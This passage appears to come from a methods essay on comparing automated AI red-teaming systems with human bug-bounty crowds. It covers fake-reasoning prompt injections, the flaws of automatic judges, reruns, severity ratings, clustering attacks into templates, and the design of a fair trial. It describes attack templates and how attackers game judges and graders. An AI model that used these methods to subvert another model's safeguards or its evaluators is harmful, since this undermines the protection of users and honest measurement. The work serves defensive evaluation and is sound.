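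AutoPI works from a catalogue, and the agents in *Claudini* mostly combined published methods. GPT-Red, contest entrants and academic researchers all arrived at fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning. These attacks are therefore a useful test of whether machines can do more than rearrange what people have already discovered.

Discoveries from the contest and from academic research overlap. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered the attack in an OpenAI-sponsored contest on its open model, gpt-oss. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes their example, a made-up policy that lets a user with a lucky coin receive restricted information. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (August 2025) reports that the contest drew over 5,900 participants and announces the ranking of another team, which had also attacked safeguards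 that rely on a model's reasoning.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) then investigated why the attack works. They had a language model write fake reasoning in the target's style and attached it to a forbidden request, without refining it after a failure. Earlier attacks had worked on at most 4% of 313 harmful requests, while this one worked on 17% to 52% for models in the GPT-5 family and more than 80% for gpt-oss and o4-mini.

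The style of the fake reasoning mattered much more than its content. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when Ye and colleagues had a model reword the fake reasoning so that it kept the argument but no longer sounded like the target, success fell from 61% to 10%.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, who the model was treating as the speaker of a passage. They trained it on identical text with different speaker labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. On average, it gave fake reasoning a 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The models were apparently identifying the speaker by style and ignoring the label.

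Ordinary prompt injections seem to exploit the same weakness. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent leak a file, using the same command with different introductions. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like the user's words, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like them. They used the classifier only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

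Many other people were using fake reasoning by late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues identified it in 13,878 attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, of which 4.3% succeeded. This was the highest success rate among their 27 strategies, though the average for all attempts was 3.2%. They switched off reasoning in most of the models, which may have changed how well the attack worked.

Wallace and colleagues state that the attack was independently novel when GPT-Red discovered it, and they call the work by Ye and colleagues concurrent. But they don't date GPT-Red's discovery, and Ye and Cui had already entered the attack in OpenAI's contest by August 2025. The training data of GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting point, may also have included descriptions of the technique. The case therefore doesn't prove that GPT-Red invented a new class of attack without help.

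The fake-reasoning attack itself recombines old ideas. Attackers had long forged system messages and earlier turns of a conversation, and this attack forges the model's reasoning, a part of the conversation that only newer models have. People found this attack, so the objection about recombination applies to them as much as to machines.

A clearer difference is that Ye and colleagues found a cause for the attack's success. That cause links fake reasoning to ordinary injections that pose as the user, two attacks a reviewer might otherwise have put in separate failure classes. GPT-Red produced many variations of the attack, but its training rewarded it for breaking the target, not for explaining why an attack worked.

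Several attackers finding the same class of attack at around the same time may just mean that reasoning models offered an obvious new opening. A better test of invention would be to take an attacker whose training data ended before anyone had published a class of attack, and check whether it could find that class with only access to the target.

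## Check, sort and count the findings

An automated attacker that makes 100,000 attempts may report more successes than anyone has time to read, and many of them may be mistakes. Turning a reported success into a finding takes five steps:

1. Check that the attack changed only what the rules let it change.
2. Judge whether it achieved its goal.
3. Rerun it from a clean start.
4. Rate the harm it could do.
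5. Merge it with findings that share its technique.

The first step is mostly mechanical, since a program can measure an attack's length or confirm that only one email changed. Some rules need more judgement, such as the requirement in GPT-Red's training that a jailbreak resemble a plausible conversation, so Wallace and colleagues use language models for this step as well. The second step causes the most trouble. A false success may look unlike real ones, and reviewers could then count it as a new failure class.

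### Programs, models and people as judges

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used two kinds of automatic judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, for example by matching the name of the tool it called and the details it entered. A language model then read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the model read it, which kept the attack from hijacking the judge.

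A program takes little computing power and gives the same verdict every time, but it can check only what someone specified. If it checks for one particular tool call, it will miss an agent that does the same damage with another tool. A model can assess things that are hard to specify, such as whether a reply is misleading, but its verdict depends on its instructions and pass mark. Dziemian and colleagues chose a pass mark of 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it for this one. In one scenario, an attack would score 4 to 6 and count as failed if the agent ran the harmful command but hinted at where the command came from.

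Requiring concealment had a large effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those actions also satisfied the model judge. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions did. Counting every harmful action, hidden or not, would roughly double Gemini's attack success rate and quadruple Opus's. Gemini would then look about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, instead of 17 times.

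Human experts can recognise a success that nobody specified in advance and tell whether a technical answer is correct, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. They can also rule on appeals. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges decided participants' appeals. Automated attackers usually cannot appeal, so a judge that misses successes may put them at a disadvantage.

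Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automatic judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 model outputs. One judge was a classifier trained for the job, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate that each would have reported for the same outputs:

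| Judge | Harmful outputs it caught | Its "harmful" verdicts that were right | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Larger models with better instructions would presumably do better, and Gao did not tune the instructions. But changing only the judge moved the result from 3% to 53%, a bigger difference than most improvements in attacks or defences make. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that a model judge's resistance to manipulation also depends heavily on the model and its prompt template. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rest on measurements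 of low validity. A comparison between people and machines needs, at a minimum, the same judge with the same instructions for both.

### Why most reported successes can be false

Even a good judge can be wrong about most of the successes it reports if real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 attempts and 0.5% of them succeed, the same rate as for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena. The judge has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it passes 95% of real successes, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it rejects 99% of failures. It will pass 475 of the 500 real successes, but also 1% of the 99,500 failures, which is 995. If p is the share of attempts that really succeed, then:

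share of reported successes that are real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here that is 475 out of 1,470, or about a third. A second check helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's:

| Stage | Real successes | False successes | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first judge | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| After an equally good, independent second check | 451 | 10 | 98% |
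| After a second check that repeats half of the first judge's false successes | 451 | 502 | 47% |

People can do the second check because it only has to cover 1,470 attempts. At two minutes each, these would take 49 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000 attempts.

The problem gets worse as targets improve. If only 0.05% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 5% of the successes reported by the first judge would be real. People partly avoid this by filtering their own attempts, while a program that sends every attempt to the judge does not. Participants in the Arena saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. About 13% of the submissions passed. If 12% of submissions were real successes, about 93% of those passed by the judge in the example would be real.

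False successes also add up when a single success is enough to count a scenario as broken. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. An attacker can therefore appear to break more scenarios just by making more attempts.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models. People checked 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but it also reports that most ratings were at the harmless end of the scale. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the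 lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

They then tested four other judges on a sample of these outputs, half of them harmful, and found them little better than chance. This overstates how bad the judges are in ordinary use, because every output in the sample had already passed one judge, which removed the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise. But it is a fair test of whether another model can serve as a second check, and the judges did poorly. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining one usually was too. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. A better second check would be something other than a model, such as a person or a program that looks at whether the booking was really cancelled.

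Gao, and separately Schwinn and colleagues, recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. In the example above, the reported rate is 1.47% and the judge's precision is 32%. Multiplying them gives about 0.47%, close to the true rate of 0.5%. But precision depends on how common real successes are, so using a precision measured in another test can give a badly wrong estimate. The classifier in Gao's test had a precision of 84% when 45% of the outputs were harmful. Using that figure here would give 1.2%, more than twice the true rate.

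The correction also ignores real successes that the judge rejected. In the example, 25 of the 98,530 rejected attempts were real successes, so a reviewer reading at random would go through nearly 4,000 on average to find one. Estimating how many successes a judge misses takes much less work if known successes are planted among the attempts.

### How attackers exploit a judge's errors

So far the judge's errors have been accidental, but an attacker that learns from the judge's scores will tend to find and exploit them, because that can be easier than breaking the target.

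Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence meant to stop injected text from making a model output a chosen phrase. The score measured how likely the target was to produce the phrase, and the attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, and this earned a high score but showed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked results by hand to catch exploits like this.

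Attackers can also exploit checks done by programs. In one GPT-Red task, the grading program failed any answer in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues call this an "edge case" prompt and report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. Rerunning the attack would not expose the problem, because the program would make the same mistake every time.

Attackers can exploit a judge without their designers noticing any change in the score. Schwinn and colleagues studied how outputs changed as attacks were refined, including one attack that learned directly from a judge's verdicts. People did not consistently rate the outputs as more harmful as refinement went on, so some of the refinement may have been fitting noise in the scores.

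The final judge should be separate from the one that guides the attacker. People should also read the highest-scoring attacks and a random sample of the rest, since a new exploit may at first produce only a few successes. Small numbers of grading errors matter more as targets improve. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the Arena's human attacks on GPT-5.6, the automatic grader recorded one success, which human inspection showed to be an error. If 0.05% of attacks on a model truly succeed, a grader that wrongly counts one in every 2,000 failed attacks as a success will about double the measured rate.

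### Rerun each attack and rate its severity

An attack may work once by luck. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 different attacks, each with a 2% chance of working. About 20 will succeed, but if someone reruns those 20, most likely none will succeed again. The Arena's organisers ran each attack only once during the contest. When they later reran a selection of the successful ones, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. That is encouraging, but anyone who rejected attacks after one failed rerun would still miss many real weaknesses.

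A pass mark for reliability requires many reruns. As the first section showed, an attack that works 40% of the time has a 32% chance of succeeding in at least three of five runs. Over 20 runs, it still has a 24% chance of succeeding in at least half, and reducing that chance to 3% takes about 100 runs. Recording the number of successes, such as "9 of 20", is therefore better than recording only a pass or fail. Severe attacks may matter even if they work only 5% of the time, because an attacker can often repeat them.

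A judge's score does not measure severity. In one of the Arena's scenarios, the top marks went to agents that enthusiastically justified a destructive command, so the score measured how well the agent misled the user rather than how much it destroyed. For *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts rate each finding from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth (how easily similar prompts trigger the failure), novelty and reproducibility. They combined these ratings into one score, with a weight of 0.4 for severity and 0.2 for each of the others, and classed findings that scored at least 7 as high-severity. Their automated attacker found 47 vulnerabilities, mainly by testing one small open model, and 21 of them were high-severity.

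The four scales are useful, but the combined score can mislead. An attack rated 10 for severity, 3 for breadth, 3 for novelty and 5 for reproducibility scores 6.2. One rated 5 for severity and 9 on the other three scales scores 7.4, so it counts as high-severity and the first attack does not, even though the first is more dangerous. A comparison with a bounty should keep the ratings separate, particularly because a machine can easily raise its breadth and reproducibility ratings by testing more variants.

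### How the unit changes the count

Dziemian and colleagues also counted the Arena's 8,648 successful attacks by technique and by template. To identify techniques, they had one language model label each submission with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 labels. A second model turned the labels' descriptions into embeddings, and K-means, a standard algorithm, sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters. K-means puts each item in the cluster with the nearest centre, but someone has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Language models then summarised the clusters and reduced them to a short list, which the researchers checked by hand. The final list had 27 strategies.

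The final grouping of nearly 1,000 clusters into 27 strategies depended on how much detail the researchers wanted. Some of the strategies are very broad. "Argue valid justification", which covers any claim that the harmful action has a legitimate reason, applies to 138,511 attempts, about half the total. A machine and a crowd could both have used this strategy with entirely different ideas.

The strategies also overlap. When the researchers applied the 27 labels to every attempt, successful or not, attempts received four labels on average. One successful attack could therefore count towards four strategies, even if only one of them made it work. Removing one strategy at a time and rerunning the attack would show which were necessary, and a machine could do this with little effort.

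To find templates, the researchers made embeddings of the successful attacks themselves and linked any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. Every attack connected by a chain of links went into the same group, and the researchers kept groups that had worked in at least three scenarios. This left five templates, covering 117 attacks:

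| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends that the conversation is a simulation with a control panel | 63 | 21 | 0.920 |
| Starts with harmless material, then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 0.845 |
| Presents high-priority rules with striking formatting | 18 | 7 | 0.833 |
| Claims to replace the agent's guidelines with a formal protocol | 11 | 8 | 0.829 |
| Assigns the agent a false ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 0.991 |

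A different threshold would change this count, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Take four attacks, A to D, each from a different scenario. The similarity is 0.92 between A and B, 0.84 between B and C, 0.78 between C and D, and below 0.75 for every other pair.

| Threshold | Groups | Number of groups | Groups that span three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | AB, C, D | 3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | ABC, D | 2 | 1 |
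| 0.75 | ABCD | 1 | 1 |

A stricter similarity threshold produces more groups but can leave fewer that work widely. In the Arena, raising it to 0.9 would probably break up the three templates with average similarities below 0.85, leaving two of the five. Lowering it might merge some templates and add others. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 puts A and D in the same group because B and C connect them, even though A and D are not very similar.

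Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to whether attacks share a cause. Two attacks that imitate the same kind of email may use different tricks. Ye and colleagues found that fake reasoning and a forged message from the user seem to work for the same reason, although they look different. Before comparing automated red-teaming with a bug bounty, reviewers could label a few hundred pairs of attacks as "same technique" or "different", then choose the similarity threshold that best matches their labels. They should sort the attacks from both sources together and report how the result changes at nearby thresholds.

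### One record for people and machines

People and machines can be compared fairly only if their findings come with the same information. A shared record might look like this, with two invented entries for the hotel assistant from the first section:

| Field | Person's finding | Machine's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Version 3, filters on | Version 3, filters on |
| Access | Could write two reviews and see replies | Could write one review and see replies |
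| Known attacks available | Public examples | Public examples and last year's bounty reports |
| Effort before first success | 31 attempts, 6 hours | 4,200 attempts, $90 |
| Program's verdict | Booking cancelled | Dates changed |
| Second check | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer agreed |
| Successful reruns | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Worst result shown | Severe | Moderate |
| Technique | Instructions split across two reviews | Imitation of the assistant's own notes |
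| Duplicates merged | 1 | 10 |

The record should link to the exact attack, the full transcript, and the versions of the judge and its instructions, so that someone can reassess the finding if the rules change. The developer can fill in most fields automatically from its logs, so people don't have to remember how long they spent.

The table shows why the access and effort fields matter. The machine could write only one review, which ruled out the split-instruction attack. The judge also had far more chances to make a mistake on the machine's 4,200 attempts than on the person's 31, so the machine's successes need the second check more. The developer should log unsuccessful searches as well, because without them nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether an attacker failed with a technique or never tried it.

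Reviewers should assess the outcome, severity and technique without knowing whether a person or a machine made the attack. Machine-written attacks may be recognisable from their style, so reviewers should rate severity from the target's actions alone, then read the attack to classify its technique.

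## Compare the machine with the crowd on equal terms

Three studies compare automated attacks directly with human ones, and their headline results conflict. OpenAI's GPT-Red beat people easily, a search program lost to a contest crowd, and people who used scripts on a practice site did better than those who worked by hand. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies score the human attackers. A bounty's sponsor learns of every flaw that anyone reports, so a machine meant to replace the bounty has to beat the crowd's pooled result. That result counts a scenario as broken if at least one person broke it.

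| Comparison | Machine's reported result | People's reported result | People's pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and the Arena's entrants, attacking GPT-5.1 | 84% | 13% | At least 35% of scenarios |
| Genetic search and a contest crowd, attacking 29 combinations of model and defence | 69% | 100% | 100% of scenarios |
| Scripted and manual attacks on the practice site Crucible | 69.5% | 47.6% | 28 of 30 challenges |

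The pooled results in the first and last rows are calculations from published data.

### GPT-Red's 84% and the crowd's 13%

OpenAI made its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the contest's 13 targets. OpenAI announced that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, but in the accompanying paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as average attack success rate. If the whole crowd broke only 13% of the scenarios, GPT-Red beat hundreds of people combined by more than six to one. But the 13% may be an average over individual human attacks, in which case the crowd as a whole could have broken far more scenarios.

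The Arena's own data practically rule out the first reading. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks that broke GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied only 108, so the crowd must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, or 35%. The crowd's share could be 13% only if OpenAI's copy left out most of the scenarios that people had broken.

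The crowd probably broke GPT-5.1 in well over 35% of the scenarios. The same calculation gives a minimum of five scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, which has 44 attacks in the benchmark, but the crowd broke it in 13. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so people presumably had fewer than 37 scenarios in which to attack it. The benchmark has about seven attacks for each combination of model and scenario that someone broke, and at that rate GPT-5.1's 109 attacks would come from about 16 scenarios. If the second wave had half of the 37 scenarios, the crowd broke GPT-5.1 in roughly the same share of them as GPT-Red did.

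The 13% is not the contest's success rate per attempt either, because even against the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 8.5% of attempts succeeded. The figure most likely comes from how OpenAI set up the test. Each item in its dataset combined an environment with an attack written by a person. The researchers removed that attack and had a model write a new one. The human figure would then be the share of the original attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, and people had probably written many of them for other models. In Gray Swan's benchmark, only 109 of the 2,679 attacks came from successful attempts against GPT-5.1.

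Another result also fits this explanation. Wallace and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-5.5 write a single attack without trying it on the target, and the attack did about as well as people's attacks. Entrants in the Arena could try an attack, read the response and revise. One untested attack should not match attacks revised in this way, but it could well match attacks that people had developed on a different target.

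The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than the announcement suggests. An attack that GPT-Red has tested and refined on GPT-5.1 is much more likely to work than a typical human attack from the collection, but it is unknown whether GPT-Red broke more scenarios than the crowd.

The two sides also worked under different conditions:

| | Arena entrants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | The whole conversation so far and the exact action to trigger | The goal, and usually the user's latest message and the text to be altered |
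| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | The agent's response, sometimes with token probabilities and judges' comments |
| Tools | A web page | A terminal for writing and running programs |
| Tries | Repeated attempts, spread over 13 models | Repeated test queries, then one final attack |
| Experience | Anything from none to years | Long training against OpenAI's models, though not on these scenarios |

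People had better information in some ways, while GPT-Red had better feedback and tools. GPT-5.1 also received fewer attempts than any other model in the contest. On several other models, successes became more frequent after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because people had found a good technique and started reusing it. The crowd may not have reached that point with GPT-5.1.

The target's settings may have differed too. The Arena's organisers switched off reasoning for most models, while Wallace and colleagues set it to high for their robustness tests. Reasoning seems to make models slightly harder to attack. The Arena's attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. If OpenAI used the high setting here, GPT-Red faced a slightly harder target than people did. Both tests left out the separate filters that a product would have.

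The Arena's rule that attacks must stay hidden from the user could matter more. Among the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of harmful actions passed the judge's check for this. If OpenAI's copy of the Arena did not enforce the rule, GPT-Red's success rate could be two to four times what it would have been under the contest's judging.

Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to query the target, which also considerably raised the success of the untrained GPT-5.5. Training added to the lead, as GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries and also tended to make more. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers.

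### A crowd of 500 and one search program

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues used pooled human results from the start. They ran a contest with more than 500 participants on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and their genetic search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. Each scenario paired a task and a defence with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search broke 20 of the 29 (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario.

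The crowd won with less information than the automated search had. Participants saw a false name for each model and didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Participants also had a reason to spend time shortening attacks that already worked, because the shortest working attack on a challenge won $200, in addition to the $14,600 shared by the seven leaders.

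But the crowd had many more tries. Nasr and colleagues conclude that people collectively needed fewer queries than the search, and that the best participant needed only 50. The query limit in this comparison appears to apply to each participant separately. If 200 people each made 50 queries in a scenario, the crowd made 10,000 while the search made at most 800. The search also had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each new run had a 30% chance of breaking each of the nine scenarios it missed, four more runs would leave about two unbroken, bringing the search's total to 27 of 29.

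The search came closer to matching individuals than the whole crowd. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Three people who chose to attempt everything are a poor sample of red-teamers, and they did not spend the same effort on each scenario. Still, the search was about as good as a dedicated participant. The crowd that beat it had hundreds of people, who succeeded on different scenarios.

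Although the pooled success rate was 100%, very few individual submissions succeeded in some cases. When GPT-5 Mini had Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model used. On one travel task, the rate for GPT-5 was 0.0% both with and without a filter. Either those cases were not among the 29 shared scenarios, or some attacks worked but don't show up in the rates, which are rounded and count only attacks that also left the user's task complete. The 100% therefore applies to the 29 shared scenarios and not necessarily to the whole contest.

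The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so its loss is weak evidence of how an attacker built on a model from late 2026 would perform. It is better evidence that one strong attacker can beat most participants in a crowd and still miss nearly a third of what the whole crowd finds.

### People with scripts on Crucible

Crucible is a public site where people practise attacks on language models, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string or the contents of a private database table. Its owner, Dreadnode, also builds automated attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 people on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

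The study treats one person's whole effort on one challenge as a single case. People who used any automation solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand. Automation here means that a person wrote or ran a script, so the study doesn't directly measure how well a machine works alone.

Few people automated their attacks. Automation occurred in 347 of about 6,600 combinations of person and challenge, or 5.2%. The paper describes this figure as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another, but it appears to be neither. People succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they used only scripts, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they mixed scripts with manual work. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining human creativity with automation. This may still be good advice, because people stuck on a hard challenge are probably the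 most likely to try both.

People chose whether to use scripts, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who write scripts are probably more skilled or more determined than average. The manual group also includes everyone who tried a few messages and left. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% never solved anything.

The labelling method made this worse. Mulla and colleagues first classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to label less obvious cases. A person who gave up after five messages therefore counted as manual almost by definition, so the labels partly measured persistence. The labels were also biased in the other direction, because somebody who solves a challenge in three messages has no reason to write a script. This helps explain why successful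 manual attempts were about five times faster at the median.

The results for each challenge suggest that script users did not succeed more often simply because they chose easier challenges. If manual users had divided their efforts among the 30 challenges in the same proportions as script users, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. Automation also had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although fewer than ten people used it in 17 of the 30. Most of the gap is therefore a difference in success on the same challenges, and it must come from some mixture of better tools, more skill and more tries.

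The number of attempts could explain much of the difference between automated and manual results. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8. One scripted session solved the database challenge on its 614th attempt, after many small changes to the wording and the database commands. Few people would have had the patience to make that many attempts by hand. In a manual session, one person extracted a secret string in 12 attempts by turning the request into a riddle.

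Manual users solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, and script users solved 29. The manual group had about 18 times as many entries, so these similar totals don't prove equal skill. But a company that had posted the 30 challenges as a bounty would have learned almost as much from the manual users alone. Only script users solved the other two challenges. In one of these, about half of the 33 participants used scripts, and all nine who solved it had used automation.

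### How the number of tries changes a success rate

Suppose that each try has the same probability p of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5%, the chance grows like this:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
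| 500 | 92% |

An attacker who learns nothing between tries can thus raise their chance of success from 4% to about 90% by making as many attempts as an average scripted session on Crucible instead of an average manual one. A machine that succeeds in 92% of scenarios and a person who succeeds in 0.5% could be equally skilled if the machine has 500 tries at each scenario and the person has one.

In reality, attempts are not independent and scenarios vary in difficulty. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the others has a 1% chance of success. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, but after 500 attempts per scenario the attacker will have broken about half the scenarios instead of 92%. The Arena's results for Claude Opus 4.5 are closer to this example. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 320 per scenario, with a success rate of 0.5%.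 The formula predicts that they would break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Reliably converting a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario therefore requires data for each scenario, so the organiser has to record both rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published comparisons of attack methods. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack, on a version of Llama 2. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got only one. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two medicines using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

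Researchers tried the simplest possible attack on the smaller Llama 2. They sent each forbidden request unchanged and sampled 50 responses with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study with about 50 tries, the best of 17 published jailbreaks scored 88%. The five-point gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. A test of an automated attacker should therefore include repeated sampling of unchanged requests as a baseline.

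### Why the same label can hide different measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). GPT-Red's 84% and the human attackers' 13% probably fail the first condition, because one rate covers attacks refined on the target and the other covers attacks mostly made elsewhere.

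Using the same judge for both sides does not guarantee the second, because its sensitivity and specificity may differ between human and machine attacks. If the true success rate is α, then on average:

measured success rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

Suppose people and a machine each truly succeed half the time. Both kinds of attack go to one judge, which is right 80% of the time on each:

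| | Real successes passed | Failures passed | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's attacks | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| Machine's attacks | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The machine seems to lead by 14 points, although neither side is better and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same measured rates in an example about two target models, but they argue that the problem affects attack methods too. For instance, gibberish strings may make a target produce confused text that a judge mistakes for harmful advice. People rarely write them, so this error would mostly favour machines.

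The goals themselves can be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that another study had used to rank jailbreaks. Some asked only for tips on using dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites charge. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An attacker can score well on such a set without finding anything that a bounty programme would pay for.

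Success rates can mislead even when the model, task and organiser stay the same. In one task of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence. When the organisers added the PromptGuard filter, 23.8% succeeded. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to hijack. More likely, different people took part, or they arrived with attacks that had already worked on the undefended version. If these changes can more than double a rate, they could easily account for differences between separate studies.

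### How to run a fair trial

A trial that avoids these problems would put people and machines in front of the same systems at the same time. It needs eight steps:

1. **Freeze the target.** The organiser fixes the model's version, reasoning setting, tools and filters for the whole trial, and gives people and machines the same copy. If the developer patches a flaw that one side has found, the other side faces a harder target.
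2. **Use new scenarios.** Neither side should have seen them before, and the developer should keep them out of the machine's training. Outside experts should confirm that success in each would count as a finding in a real bounty.
3. **Match the rules and information.** Both sides write in the same places, see the same parts of the conversation and get the same feedback. If the machine's builder wants to use token probabilities, the organiser should report that as a separate run, because outside attackers usually lack them. Both sides also start with the same collection of known attacks.
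4. **Reward the same thing.** A prize for the shortest attack and a score for the number of scenarios broken would send the two sides after different things. Paying people for each new scenario they break, and scoring the machine the same way, would avoid this.
5. **Record all effort.** The log includes every attempt, successful or not, along with people's hours and prizes and the machine's computing costs. Training and staff time belong in the machine's costs too, listed separately because its owner can spread them over many tests.
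6. **Check the judge on each side.** People who don't know the source of an attack review a random sample of passes and failures from both sides. The organiser then calculates the judge's error rates separately for human and machine attacks and corrects the results.
7. **Include a baseline.** A simple program makes as many attempts as the machine by rewording a few standard attacks at random.
8. **Compare pooled results with pooled results.** The organiser counts the scenarios that anyone in the crowd broke and the scenarios that any run of the machine broke, and reports individual results alongside them.

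Equal effort can mean equal attempts or equal spending. A trial with equal attempts measures who uses each try better, and it favours people, who tend to think longer between tries. If spending is equal instead, the trial measures what a company gets for its money and probably favours the machine. The organiser can make both comparisons from one trial by plotting the number of scenarios broken against attempts and then against cost.

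Suppose the trial has 40 scenarios and 100 participants, who make 50,000 attempts in total. The machine also makes 50,000, divided into five independent runs:

| | Broken by one participant or run, on average | Broken by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 6 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| 5 machine runs | 24 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The machine broke four times as many scenarios as the average participant, but the participants together broke five more than the machine. A company deciding whether to cancel its bounty needs the comparison with the whole crowd. It would also want to know how large a crowd one machine run can replace. The organiser can find out by drawing random groups of 5, 10 or 20 participants from the log, counting the scenarios each group broke together, and finding the group size at which the average reaches 24, the machine's total.

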